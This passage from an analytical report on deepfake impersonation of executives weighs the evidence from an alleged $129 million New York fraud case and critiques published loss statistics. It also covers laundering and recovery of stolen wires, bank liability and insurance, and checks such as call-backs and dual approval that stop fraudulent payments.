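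The success rate does not look higher than before either. If the guess that about two dozen companies paid is right, and the group approached at least two thousand, then at most about 1.2 per cent paid. The false Le Drian succeeded with 2 per cent of his targets. The comparison is very rough, because "targeted" may mean a single unanswered email in New York and a series of phone calls in France, but it gives no reason to think that cloned voices made companies easier to defraud.

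Other parts of the indictment support the view that AI changes little. The emails, the NDAs and the use of real lawyers' names would have worked in 2015. The alleged script for the lawyer's calls was handwritten. Palmer notes that it is unclear whether the group used deepfakes of the lawyers. If Soall used his own voice, as the script might suggest, he needed no AI to give the final instructions to pay.

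The indictment also contains little about languages. The victims it itemises are all in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the callers could have worked entirely in English. It is impossible to tell from the evidence published so far how much of the $129 million the group would have taken without AI, although the Guardian and other newspapers understandably put AI in their headlines.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

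The most useful fact would be how well each employee who paid knew the real executive. If most of them had never spoken to the chief executive, a confident stranger could probably have deceived them, and the cloned voice added little. If many talked to the chief executive every week, the calls probably could not have worked without a good imitation. Prosecutors could find this out by asking the employees, and may already have done so.

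Records of the calls that failed would also help. Thousands of alleged targets did not pay, and some of them may have spoken to a fake chief executive. If the group used the software on only some calls, investigators could compare the success rates of the two kinds of call. However, callers might have reserved the cloned voice for the most promising targets, which would make it look more effective than it is. A change in the success rate when the group first adopted the software would be more convincing evidence of its effect.

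An experiment would avoid that problem. Companies could agree to let their employees receive a test request for payment, supposedly from their chief executive. Some employees, chosen at random, would hear a clone of the chief executive's voice, and the others would hear an unfamiliar voice. The organisers would stop every payment before any money moved. Comparing employees who know the chief executive well with those who don't would show whether the clone's effect depends on familiarity.

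Such a test would have to be large if few people fall for either version. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 2 to 4 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,100 employees in each group. If the cloned voice raised success from 20 to 40 per cent, about 80 in each group would be enough. One big company could host the smaller test, though it would probably need volunteers from outside its finance department.

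## How common are such thefts, and how large are the losses?

Nobody knows how much fraudsters steal each year with deepfakes of executives. The best official figures cover business email compromise as a whole, which cost the people and companies that complained to the FBI about $3.05 billion in 2025. Complaints that mentioned AI account for about $30 million of that, which is almost certainly an underestimate of losses involving AI. Much larger figures also circulate, such as $1.28 billion in deepfake fraud losses in 2025 and a forecast of $40 billion for 2027, but they are of little use for estimating thefts from companies.

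### Business email compromise in the United States

The $3.05 billion figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which adds up complaints to IC3, the bureau's complaint centre. The 2022 complaints and losses in the table come from the consultancy Deloitte, which quotes rounded FBI figures.

| Year | Complaints | Losses (US$) | Average loss (US$) | Share of all losses in IC3 complaints |
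|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21,832 | about 2.7 billion | about 125,000 | 26% |
| 2023 | 21,489 | 2.947 billion | 137,132 | 24% |
| 2024 | 21,442 | 2.770 billion | 129,193 | 17% |
| 2025 | 24,768 | 3.047 billion | 123,005 | 15% |

Losses rose by 3 per cent between 2023 and 2025, more slowly than prices. Complaints rose by 15 per cent, so the average loss fell. Voice conversion became fast enough for a phone call in the same period, and if this had led to a wave of large thefts, total losses should have risen faster. Companies may have become better at stopping older kinds of fraud, which would hide some growth in the new kind, but a very large increase would be hard to hide.

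The category is much wider than CEO fraud. It includes thefts from home buyers who receive false bank details, such as a group who wired more than $449,000 in 2025 after an email from someone posing as their lawyers. People aged 60 or over filed 4,566 of the 2025 complaints, some for a business and some for themselves. The FBI doesn't publish a separate figure for cases in which fraudsters pose as executives.

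### Figures from other countries

Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre put losses to payment redirection scams, its nearest equivalent category, at A$152.6 million in 2024. The Centre combines reports from several bodies, including banks and the police. The Australian Signals Directorate, which uses only reports to the government's ReportCyber website, counted nearly A$84 million in business email compromise losses in the year to June 2024. The two periods overlap by only six months, but much of the difference probably comes from the agencies' different sources.

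The A$190 million in Information Age's headline is larger than either figure, but it is not a count of Australian losses.

The trade body UK Finance is unusual in counting CEO fraud separately. Its annual totals, which come from British banks, have usually been below £20 million. The British company in the New York case allegedly lost around £9 million, so one theft could make up a large part of a year's total. Europol, the European Union's police agency, describes these frauds in its threat assessments but does not publish an annual loss figure.

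### Complaints that mention AI

In its figures for 2025, the FBI introduced an "AI Related" label for complaints in which the "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". That year 22,364 complaints received the label, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams made up $632 million of this. Business email compromise accounted for 135 of the labelled complaints and $30.3 million, or about 1 per cent of all losses from business email compromise.

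A reference to AI is a loose test. The count would presumably include a complaint about a fake investment in an AI trading program, even if the fraudster had used no AI. It would also include a complaint from a victim who only suspects that a voice was cloned.

The breakdown by type of crime is incomplete as well. The published categories add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves about $95 million unassigned. The FBI doesn't explain the gap, but about a quarter of all its complaints for 2025 are also missing from the main list of crime types, so analysts may not have assigned every complaint to a type. Even if all $95 million belonged to business email compromise, AI-related losses would be about 4 per cent of that category's total losses.

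Victims often cannot tell whether a fraudster used AI. Few companies record their calls, and a recording would not be conclusive because listeners and detection software make so many mistakes. An email written by a chatbot may look like any other. An employee who still believes the boss called has no reason to mention AI, and may remember little about the voice by the time the company discovers the theft. Other victims may blame AI to excuse their mistake.

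The FBI thinks its count is too low. It compares the $632 million with more than $8 billion in total investment scam losses and concludes that many victims don't realise AI was involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* goes further and suggests that most victims can't recognise it. The FBI's conclusion may be right, but the comparison doesn't support it, because most victims did not mention AI and some of them will have been defrauded without it.

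### The alleged US$129 million and a year of American losses

The $129 million allegedly stolen in the New York case equals 4.2 per cent of the business email compromise losses in the FBI's 2025 figures. Over the 19 months of the alleged scheme, the thefts would average about $81 million a year, or 2.7 per cent of those losses.

Some of the alleged losses may be missing from the FBI's total, so even that percentage is not a true share. IC3 counts only losses that victims report on its website, whereas prosecutors can find a theft in bank records. A British company may never have filed a complaint, although IC3 accepts them from abroad. Foreign complaints accounted for almost $1.6 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to IC3 for all crimes in 2025. FBI analysts can also adjust the loss a victim reports, and nobody outside the case knows whether prosecutors made similar adjustments.

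These thefts would be unusually large. The six itemised losses average about 43 times the FBI's average loss for 2025. If the guess of two dozen victims is right, the number of victims would equal 0.1% of the complaints to the FBI, and their losses would equal about 4% of the total reported.

The alleged thefts also suggest that the FBI's AI count misses a lot. Even if all $30.3 million came from this case, it would be less than a quarter of the $129 million. Some of the rest was allegedly stolen in 2024 or 2026. The remainder must come from companies that did not complain to IC3, did not mention AI, or filed complaints that analysts left unclassified.

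### Totals from a company that sells detection

Many of the totals in news articles come from Resemble AI, which sells software for generating voices and detecting fakes. Resemble AI's *2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) puts losses for 2025 at $1.28 billion. The company compiled its database from media coverage and found 1,567 separate incidents in 3,253 news stories, according to SecurityBrief UK. More than 80 per cent of the incidents had no loss figure.

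The report divides the losses into $1.34 billion from consumers and $74.9 million from companies, which add up to $1.41 billion instead of $1.28 billion. PYMNTS's *Resemble AI Raises $13 Million to Tackle ‘Deepfake Crisis’* reports that Resemble AI gave another figure for the same year, $1.56 billion, in a funding announcement. A single consumer case accounts for $700 million, so the total depends heavily on whether that case is real, is correctly dated and involved a deepfake.

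The relevant figure for CEO fraud, $74.9 million, comes from 41 incidents, but 71 per cent of them had no known loss, so the total rests on only about 12 cases. The largest loss is $35 million. Resemble AI's *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) has an entry dated August 2025 that combines a hack of the airline Qantas with a $35 million transfer obtained by imitating a company director. In October 2021, Forbes described a theft of that size and kind that took place in early 2020. If Resemble AI took an old case from a new article and included it in the annual total, nearly half of the corporate losses for 2025 belong to another year.

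The quarterly reports are even less reliable. Resemble AI put losses at $200 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Security Magazine's *Deepfake-enabled fraud caused more than $200 million in losses* (2025). Resemble AI's *Q2 2025 AI Deepfake Security Report* (2025) put them at $347.2 million from 487 incidents. For the third quarter the company claimed 2,031 "unique" incidents, more than it later found in the whole year, so it had evidently counted many of them more than once. Its list for that quarter also includes a police department that accidentally altered a photograph of seized drugs when it used ChatGPT to add a logo.

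Other databases built from news articles have similar problems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of harm from AI. One of its entries, *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026), is based on an article in which experts gave general warnings about scams.

Totals based on news reports can also be far too low. The thefts alleged in New York would alone exceed Resemble AI's total of $74.9 million for companies, but the public did not hear of them until months after the annual report came out.

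Resemble AI expects losses of $5.8 billion in 2026, according to the summary in *Deepfake Threat Report*. That is the $1.28 billion multiplied by 4.5. The forecast is close to meaningless because one case accounts for more than half of the $1.28 billion.

### Surveys about being targeted

Palmer (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*, reports that three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. A quarter of the victims had lost more than $1 million. Pogorelec (2026), in *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one*, appears to cover the same survey and attributes it to Pindrop, a company that sells deepfake detection.

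A rough calculation shows why such answers can't simply be scaled up. The United States has about 20,000 companies with 500 or more employees. If three quarters of them had faced an incident and a quarter of those had lost at least $1 million, their losses would total at least $3.75 billion, more than the FBI's total for all business email compromise, with or without AI. The respondents may have been unusual, "victims" may have meant a much smaller group, or companies may not report most of their losses to the FBI. Respondents may also have counted costs other than stolen money, such as investigations.

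In another American survey that month, only a quarter of financial institutions reported deepfake incidents (Wilson, 2026, *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents*). Banks are obvious targets, so they are unlikely to face only a third as many incidents as everyone else. It is more likely that the surveys differed in their questions and in who answered. A suspected incident can also be anything from an odd voicemail to a large theft.

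Shufti, which sells identity checks, projected a sixfold rise in deepfake identity fraud in 2026, according to Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026). Shufti's data consists of fraud attempts, including forged documents. Attempts could rise sixfold without any increase in losses if the checks caught them all.

### Deloitte's $40 billion

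Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. This is probably the most widely repeated figure. The 2023 starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that IC3 recorded that year for all internet crime, including investment scams and faked romances, so the $40 billion is a forecast for fraud in general. Deepfakes of executives would be a small part of it.

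Deloitte's staff scored each of the FBI's 26 types of fraud by how much generative AI might increase it. They then assumed growth rates for three scenarios, called conservative, base and aggressive. The method relies on expert judgment and past trends, not on a count of frauds that used AI.

Total losses in IC3 complaints reached $20.9 billion in 2025, close to the forecast path to $40 billion. However, complaints that mention AI accounted for only 4 per cent of those losses, so the match does not show that AI caused the growth.

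The forecast for email fraud has been much less accurate. Deloitte estimated losses of about $11.5 billion by 2027 in its aggressive scenario. To reach that level, the FBI's figure for business email compromise would have to nearly double in 2026 and again in 2027, after growing by 3 per cent in the previous two years combined.

### Silence, double counting and attempts

Companies have strong reasons to keep a theft quiet, and no one has measured how many do. The Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group, tried to account for unreported online crime of all kinds. It estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion in 2025, about seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) from TransUnion, a credit reference company, estimated losses of $99 billion from what consumers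 reported. Neither estimate shows how often companies keep thefts quiet.

The Federation also estimated losses of $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, which equals the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same factor of about seven. Adding this to the $148.2 billion would count the same losses twice, because the FBI puts its AI label on complaints that it already counts under categories such as investment fraud and business email compromise. beSpacific nevertheless describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to the $148.2 billion.

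Duplicates are a smaller problem in the FBI's own totals. Some people file more than one complaint, but analysts remove repeated losses where they can. A total can also be too high if it counts attempted thefts as losses, such as the $2.85 million that a New York bank's back office stopped in 2024. Counts based on news stories can include ordinary impersonations that journalists wrongly called deepfakes.

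The table ranks the main figures by how much they can tell a company about deepfake CEO fraud.

| Figure | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $3.05 billion, 2025 | All business email compromise in complaints to the FBI | High for the wider category, but CEO fraud is an unknown part of it |
| US$129 million, 2024–26 | One alleged scheme, from prosecutors | Moderate: specific, but untested in court |
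| $30.3 million, 2025 | Business email compromise complaints to the FBI that mention AI | Low to moderate: probably far too low |
| $74.9 million, 2025 | Corporate deepfake fraud in the news, from Resemble AI | Low: about 12 cases, one possibly from 2020 |
| $1.28 billion, 2025 | All deepfake fraud in the news, from Resemble AI | Very low: mostly consumer losses, over half from one case |
| Three quarters of organisations, 2026 | Suspected incidents, from the survey in Palmer | Very low: says nothing about how many paid |
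| $40 billion, 2027 | All US fraud that AI might increase, from Deloitte | None for deepfakes of executives |

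## Where does the money go, and who bears the loss?

Prosecutors allege that the money in the New York case went to bank accounts in nine countries and then into cryptocurrency. Banks and police can often freeze much of a stolen payment if the company reports it within a day or two. The company usually loses whatever they don't recover. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, a bank that carries out an authorised employee's order rarely has to refund the money, and many insurance policies cover only a small part of such a theft.

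### From mule accounts to cryptocurrency

The wires went to the United States, Spain, Portugal, Greece, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Austria, Slovakia and China, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the press release. Prosecutors say conspirators controlled the receiving accounts. Police call these mule accounts, meaning accounts that receive stolen money and pass it on. Public descriptions of the charges don't show how much went to each country or who opened the accounts.

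Some money mules take part knowingly. In March 2026, police in Malaysia raided a group that Singapore's police and a bank had identified as the source of a series of scam accounts. They seized 83 phones and 45 bank-issued login devices. Police in Singapore then arrested 18 people who, they say, had knowingly opened accounts or given up their login details for money, as the Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026) reports.

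Other mules are victims themselves. The FBI describes a house buyer in Missouri who wired more than $1.3 million to a mule account in March 2025. The account's owner had fallen for an overpayment scam, in which a fraudster sends someone too much money and asks for the excess back. The owner had instructions to send $1 million to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank had frozen the account after the first theft, so it queried the new payment, and the Oregon bank recalled it.

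Investigators can get a name from a mule account, but it often isn't the thief's. The bank can also see where the money went next. If it went abroad, American investigators can't order the foreign bank to open its records. They have to ask that country's authorities, and the money may have moved again before they get an answer. Five of the nine countries use the euro, so money could pass between them without a currency exchange.

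Large laundering networks use many accounts. The US Department of Justice's *Officials Announce International Operation Targeting Transnational Criminal Organization* describes a network called QQAAZZ, which allegedly kept hundreds of company and personal accounts around the world. Its members moved money between the accounts and sometimes converted it into cryptocurrency through "tumbling" services, which mix many people's coins to hide where each came from.

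In the New York case, prosecutors say the group converted the money into cryptocurrency to conceal its source, ownership and control. Most cryptocurrencies have a public record of every payment, so anyone can follow the coins from one address to the next without asking a bank. But the record doesn't name the people who control the addresses, so to identify them investigators often have to wait until the coins reach an exchange that checks its customers' identities.

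Launderers can also swap one cryptocurrency for another whose payments are recorded separately. Investigators then have to work out which payment in the second record continues the trail from the first. Thai police found such swaps in a case where one 20-year-old suspect's digital wallet had handled more than $122.5 million in ten months, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026).

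Stopping the money is harder than following it. Dark Reading's *Interpol Leverages Global System to Curtail Fraud Payments* explains that cryptocurrency often bypasses banks, so police may have nobody to ask to freeze it. Still, an exchange can lock a customer's account, and some issuers of dollar-linked coins can disable the coins at a particular address.

### The alleged boast about $400 million

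The defendant Hazan allegedly boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years. Prosecutors also quote him as calling himself "number one all over the world" among professional money launderers. Bot Mutiny and Edelson both give the period as three years, but some coverage misstates it, perhaps because Hazan also allegedly claimed to have been laundering money since 1994.

Prosecutors have not published evidence for the boasted figure, and a launderer who wants clients has reason to exaggerate. If the figure were true, most of the money would have come from outside this case, since it is about three times the whole alleged theft. Working for several groups would not be unusual, as INTERPOL (2026) reports that criminal networks increasingly collaborate with specialised launderers.

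### How a bank recalls a wire

A company that discovers such a fraud should call its own bank first. In a wire transfer, the sending bank takes money from the company's account and instructs the receiving bank, sometimes through another bank, to credit the recipient. The sending bank can cancel the order before it goes out. Once the receiving bank has accepted the payment, the sending bank can only send a recall request, which the receiving bank may refuse.

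The receiving bank may hesitate to return the money, because the account holder is its customer and may insist that the payment was for a real deal. If the bank returns the money and the fraud report is wrong, the customer could sue. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* therefore advises victims to request, along with the recall, a letter of indemnity, which is a promise to cover the receiving bank's losses if it should not have returned the money. The bank can freeze the account while it decides, and it may want the holder's consent or a court order before it pays anything back.

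The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, founded in 2018, tries to speed up the freeze. It sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank, and if the money has already moved on, it can ask the next bank to freeze it. This can work when private requests fail. The home buyers who wired more than $449,000 in 2025 told their bank about the fraud, but their lawyers could not reach the receiving bank. After the buyers complained to the FBI's complaint centre, the team learned that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

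For accounts abroad, the team works with the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which asks its foreign counterpart to stop the payment. FinCEN is most likely to succeed when victims report a wire within 72 hours (FinCEN, 2026). Reporting within that time was then a condition for an international request, according to ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), a guide from the American title insurance industry. The wire also had to be for at least $50,000, and the bank had to have already sent a recall notice.

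Even 72 hours can be too long, because a mule can empty an account the day the money arrives. Each further transfer adds another bank to contact, perhaps where it is the middle of the night.

### How much comes back

The Recovery Asset Team froze 58 per cent of the money in the cases it took up in 2025. The FBI publishes total and domestic figures, and the difference between them gives the losses and success rate for international cases.

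| Destination of the wire | Cases | Losses (US$) | Frozen (US$) | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,574 | 833.0 million | 507.0 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | 331.0 million | 172.0 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | 1,163.9 million | 679.0 million | 58% |

These rates are probably better than the average victim can expect, because the team's cases may not include people who report too late. The $679 million covers several kinds of fraud but equals only 22 per cent of the losses from business email compromise alone in that year's complaints.

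Victims don't always get frozen money back quickly. Between 20 January 2025 and mid-April 2026, FinCEN's programme for wires sent abroad stopped $268.2 million and recovered $157.3 million for American victims. Some of the difference may still be in foreign accounts, pending a court ruling on who owns it.

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has a similar system called Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP), through which police in one country can ask another country to block a payment. According to INTERPOL, I-GRIP helped to intercept more than $500 million between its launch in 2022 and 2024. INTERPOL gives that figure without the total that police tried to block, so a success rate can't be calculated from it. INTERPOL also reports that a global operation in early 2026 intercepted $293 million, but I-GRIP was only one of the methods police used.

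Some victims have recovered all or nearly all of their money. In 2024, a commodity firm in Singapore sent $42.3 million to a fake supplier's account in Timor-Leste. According to INTERPOL, the authorities there found $39.3 million still in the account, and investigators later recovered another $2.6 million. In 2025, a Korean steel company got back all of the $3.91 million it had sent to Dubai, according to INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation*. The Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leads To The Recovery Of Over Usd 6.6 Million* (2026) describes another full recovery, from Oman, after a firm discovered the fraud the day after it paid. Police publicise their successes, so these cases are weak evidence of the usual outcome.

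### Two recoveries in Singapore

A fraud in Singapore in March 2025 closely resembled the alleged New York scheme. On 24 March someone posing as a multinational's chief financial officer contacted one of its finance directors on WhatsApp. A fake lawyer then phoned the director to stress confidentiality, and the director signed a nondisclosure agreement. On 25 March he joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of the chief executive and others. The next day he sent over $499,000 to a local company's account that the fraudsters controlled.

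On 27 March the impostors asked for another $1.4 million. The director realised something was wrong and called his bank, HSBC, which immediately alerted the police. By then the fraudsters had moved more than $494,000, or 99 per cent of the money, to Hong Kong. Police there withheld all of it on 28 March, and police in Singapore seized the remaining $5,000 or so, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025).

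The impostors' second request exposed the fraud one day after the payment, while the money was still in bank accounts. Without that request, the director might not have noticed until the impostors had converted the money into cryptocurrency.

A larger theft a year later, in April 2026, ended less well. Someone posing as a group's chairman phoned the chief executive of a Singapore company on WhatsApp about an acquisition. The company sent $36.3 million from 13 April until the chief executive checked with the real chairman on 17 April. Police seized $9.7 million in Singapore, but about $26.5 million had already gone to Hong Kong. Authorities there seized just over $11.1 million, partly from cryptocurrency wallets. The two seizures amount to about 57 per cent of the money, close to the FBI's average and slightly less than the share of Fideuram's money that banks and courts secured.

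### Why an American bank seldom has to refund the payment

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law, governs most business wire transfers. Every state has adopted this article. Under it, who bears the loss depends on who gave the order rather than why they gave it.

If a hacker gets into a company's account and sends a wire, the bank must normally refund the money because the company did not authorise the order. The company may still bear the loss if it had agreed to a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a one-time code, and the bank followed that procedure in good faith.

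If an employee sends a wire because a fake chief executive asked for it, the order usually still binds the company, because the company authorized that employee to send wires and the employee really did send this one. The company can argue that its bank should have noticed something odd, but courts often reject ordinary negligence claims about matters that Article 4A already covers.

The company could also try to recover the loss from the receiving bank, especially if the payee's name did not match the name on the account. The leading recent case is *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*. Studco, a metal fabricator, bought steel from Olympic Steel. According to Quimbee's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, a hacker got into Olympic's email system and told Studco that Olympic had changed banks. Studco then sent payments naming Olympic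 as the payee to an account at 1st Advantage that belonged to someone else.

A trial court ordered the credit union to pay about $550,000, but the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed that judgment on 26 March 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Credit Union's $550,000 Fraud Judgment Reversed by Appeals Court*, 2025). The appeals court held that a receiving bank may rely on the account number unless it has "actual knowledge" that the name and number don't match (Woods Rogers, *Depository Institution Not Liable in ACH Fraud Case*). The credit union's software had produced warnings about the mismatch, but no employee had read them.

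The rule lets banks process millions of payments automatically, without a person comparing "Olympic Steel" with "Olympic Steel Inc." on each one. But a bank whose staff read the warnings may become liable, so ignoring them is safer. The title of a summary by the law firm Katten, *The More You Know Can Hurt You*, alludes to this.

The decision is about Virginia's version of the Code. The credit union's lawyers, Bredehoft and Pratt (2025), stressed this in *Brief in Opposition* when Studco asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision. Courts in other states don't have to follow it, but their laws use nearly the same words.

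A stricter rule might not have helped the companies in the New York case. Studco's hacker had to use the name of a real supplier, but someone who invents a secret acquisition can tell the employee to pay whichever company holds the mule account, so the name and number match.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British rules are more generous, but not to large companies. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which someone tricks the victim into sending money. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The rules protect consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets. They don't apply to payments abroad, and the maximum refund is £85,000, about a hundredth of what the British financial technology company in the New York case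 allegedly lost.

Larger companies have to rely on general law. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank has no duty to question an instruction that its customer really gave, even if a fraudster had deceived the customer. Fiona Philipp had sent £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. The court allowed her to pursue a claim that Barclays had been too slow to try to recover the money, so a bank could still be liable if it neglects a customer's prompt request to recall a payment.

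EU law also requires banks to refund unauthorised payments but generally not payments that the customer ordered. In *Tecnoservice* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a bank isn't liable for paying the account whose number is in the order, even if the payee's name doesn't match, much as in *Studco*. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the account number before a customer sends a euro transfer. A bank that fails to do so may have to refund a payment that goes to the wrong person.

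EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on further refund rights for consumers tricked by someone posing as their bank. Those rights don't yet apply, and they would not cover a company tricked by a fake chief executive.

### What insurance covers

Companies can insure against such losses with a commercial crime or cyber policy. Older crime policies covered dishonest employees and hackers, but many excluded money that the company had handed over voluntarily. Companies that had paid an impostor therefore often argued that they were victims of computer fraud, with mixed results.

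In 2014 an employee of Medidata, a New York software company, received an email about a secret acquisition that appeared to come from the company's president, and then a call from someone posing as a lawyer. The company wired almost $4.8 million. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that Medidata's computer fraud insurance covered the loss, because the fraudsters had disguised their emails so that the company's email system displayed them as the president's. The oil company Apache lost a similar argument in 2016. Its fraud had begun with a phone call from someone posing as a supplier, and another appeals court considered the later email merely incidental.

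Losses from the alleged New York scheme might be harder to claim as computer fraud than Medidata's loss. The scheme's emails came through a genuine electronic signature service, so the group may not have needed to disguise the sending address. An insurer could also compare the calls to Apache's, although a company could reply that cloning a voice requires a computer.

Many insurers now avoid this argument by offering separate cover for social engineering, usually with a much lower limit, typically between $100,000 and $250,000, though companies can often buy more. Mississippi Silicon, a metal producer, lost about $1 million to a false supplier. Its policy covered up to $1 million for computer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering. In 2021 an appeals court agreed with the insurer that only the lower limit applied, because the company's own employees had knowingly made the transfers.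 The itemised losses of six companies in the New York case average $5.3 million, of which a $250,000 limit would cover about 5 per cent.

Insurance against this kind of fraud often comes with conditions. Some policies pay only if the employee first made a call-back check, confirming the request by calling the supposed sender on a number the company already held. Insurers want these calls made because they prevent losses. But an employee who called the real chief executive would usually have discovered the fraud and not sent the money, so the condition can exclude most of the thefts the company bought the insurance to cover.

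A policy may also cover only losses caused by someone posing as an employee, customer or supplier. A fake chief executive clearly qualifies, but the insurer might object if the payment instructions came from a fake outside lawyer.

### Employees, taxpayers and convicted fraudsters

A company might also sue the employee who paid. Peebles Media, a Scottish publisher, tried this after a credit controller sent more than £190,000 to fraudsters who posed as her boss by email. Its bank refunded £85,000, and the company sued her for the remaining sum of about £108,000. A court in Edinburgh rejected the claim in 2019. Most employees could not repay the millions at issue in the New York case even if a court ordered them to.

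Taxpayers may bear part of the loss. An American company can generally deduct a theft loss from its taxable profit if no insurer or other party reimburses it. A profitable company that lost $5 million would save about $1 million in tax at the federal rate of 21 per cent. Many American hospital systems are non-profits that don't pay this tax, so the two on the prosecutors' list may not get that relief.

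If a jury convicts any of the three men, the judge will normally have to order them to repay the victims, or the insurers that have already compensated them. How much the companies receive would depend on whether investigators can find and seize the cryptocurrency or other assets.

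## Which checks stop such a payment?

A check can stop a fraudulent payment only if the fraudster doesn't control it. An employee who hangs up and phones the chief executive on a number from the company's records should reach the real one, however convincing the imitation was. A colleague who has never spoken to the callers may notice something the employee missed. These checks take little effort, and nobody has to recognise a deepfake for them to work. But staff have to make them even when the request seems to come from the boss and the deal is supposedly secret.

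### When the fraudster supplies the second opinion

In the alleged New York scheme, the employee got the lawyer's contact details from the false chief executive, so asking the lawyer did not verify the request. The lawyer was probably also easier to impersonate than the chief executive. According to *Week 4* (2026), from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, employees know how their boss usually communicates but have little or nothing to compare a lawyer with. In the Swiss cases, the supposed boss asks whether a particular lawyer has been in touch yet. Someone posing as that lawyer then demands an urgent transfer abroad.

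Fraudsters have deceived very large companies by combining emails with phone calls. The Irish NCSC's *Protecting Against Business Email Compromise and Payment Fraud* (2025) includes the case of the German car parts maker Leoni, where a finance executive wired €40 million in 2016 after receiving emails and calls that seemed to come from the chief executive and the company's lawyers.

Fraudsters can supply the second channel of communication as well as the second person. The British NCSC's *Business email compromise* advises companies to verify important email requests by another method, such as a text message or phone call. In the alleged scheme, an employee received an email and then a call from the same supposed chief executive, and could easily have thought the call verified the email. The video meeting reassured the Arup employee in a similar way. A call verifies a request only if the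 employee makes it, to a number the requester didn't provide.

### Calling back on a known number

An employee can check a payment request by calling the executive back on the number in the staff directory. In May 2025, after criminals had used cloned voices to impersonate senior US officials, the FBI similarly advised people to find a number independently for the person supposedly contacting them, then call it. An incoming call that displays the right number does not prove who is calling, because callers can fake the display. Criminals can also hijack a number by persuading the phone company to move it to another SIM card. This is harder than faking the display, but the risk may justify confirming a payment of several million dollars in person or through the executive's assistant.

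Calling the executive to confirm the payment takes a few minutes if they answer. Fraudsters prepare for this call, and in a typical case they claim that the boss is unavailable by phone, according to the Swiss NCSC's *Week 31* (2026). A company therefore needs to decide in advance who else can confirm a payment when the chief executive can't be reached, and the payment should wait if nobody can.

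Many companies' rules may be too narrow to cover a secret acquisition. The Irish NCSC recommends a strict call-back for any change in bank details, and the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends verifying requests to change account information through a second channel. This makes sense for invoice fraud, in which a supplier the company already pays appears to have changed banks. RBS's *Does your business always use call-backs?* puts British businesses' 2023 losses to a group of scams that includes invoice fraud at £83.3 million, several times the usual annual total for CEO fraud. But the recipient in the alleged New York scheme was new, so a rule that covered only changes would not have applied, and such rules should also cover first payments.

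The employee can also check with the lawyer by calling the law firm's switchboard on the number listed on its website. The real lawyer would have said that there was no such deal.

A call-back confirms who gave an order, but not whether the order makes sense. If Fideuram's chief financial officer had called the chairman back, the chairman would have truthfully confirmed the order. A call from the chairman to Carlo Messina, whose name was on the original WhatsApp message, might have stopped the theft. Whoever first receives the request from outside has to check it, however senior they are.

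A caller's excuses can also be a warning sign. FinCEN (2024) recommends that banks verify customers live by audio or video, but warns that criminals may generate artificial responses, claim repeated technical glitches or ask to switch to another means of communication. That guidance is about people opening bank accounts, but a supposed chief executive who can't take a call on the usual number deserves the same suspicion.

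### Two approvers, or one and a signature

Under dual approval, two people must each authorise a payment. Usually one employee enters it in the bank's online system and another logs in separately to release it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, recommends a version of this for banks. It published a paper on deepfakes on 18 September 2025, according to *MAS publishes information paper on Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2025). The law firm Linklaters lists additional verification and separation of duties for high-risk transactions among its recommendations.

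A second approver helps much more if they judge the payment independently. Suppose two approvers would each miss a fraud 10 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, both miss it in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of attempts. If the second approver relies on the first in 80 per cent of cases, both miss it in 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 8.2 per cent, of attempts, which is only slightly better than the 10 per cent that a single approver would miss.

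| How often the second approver relies on the first | Frauds that both miss, per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Never | 10 |
| 20% of cases | 28 |
| 50% of cases | 55 |
| 80% of cases | 82 |
| Always | 100 |

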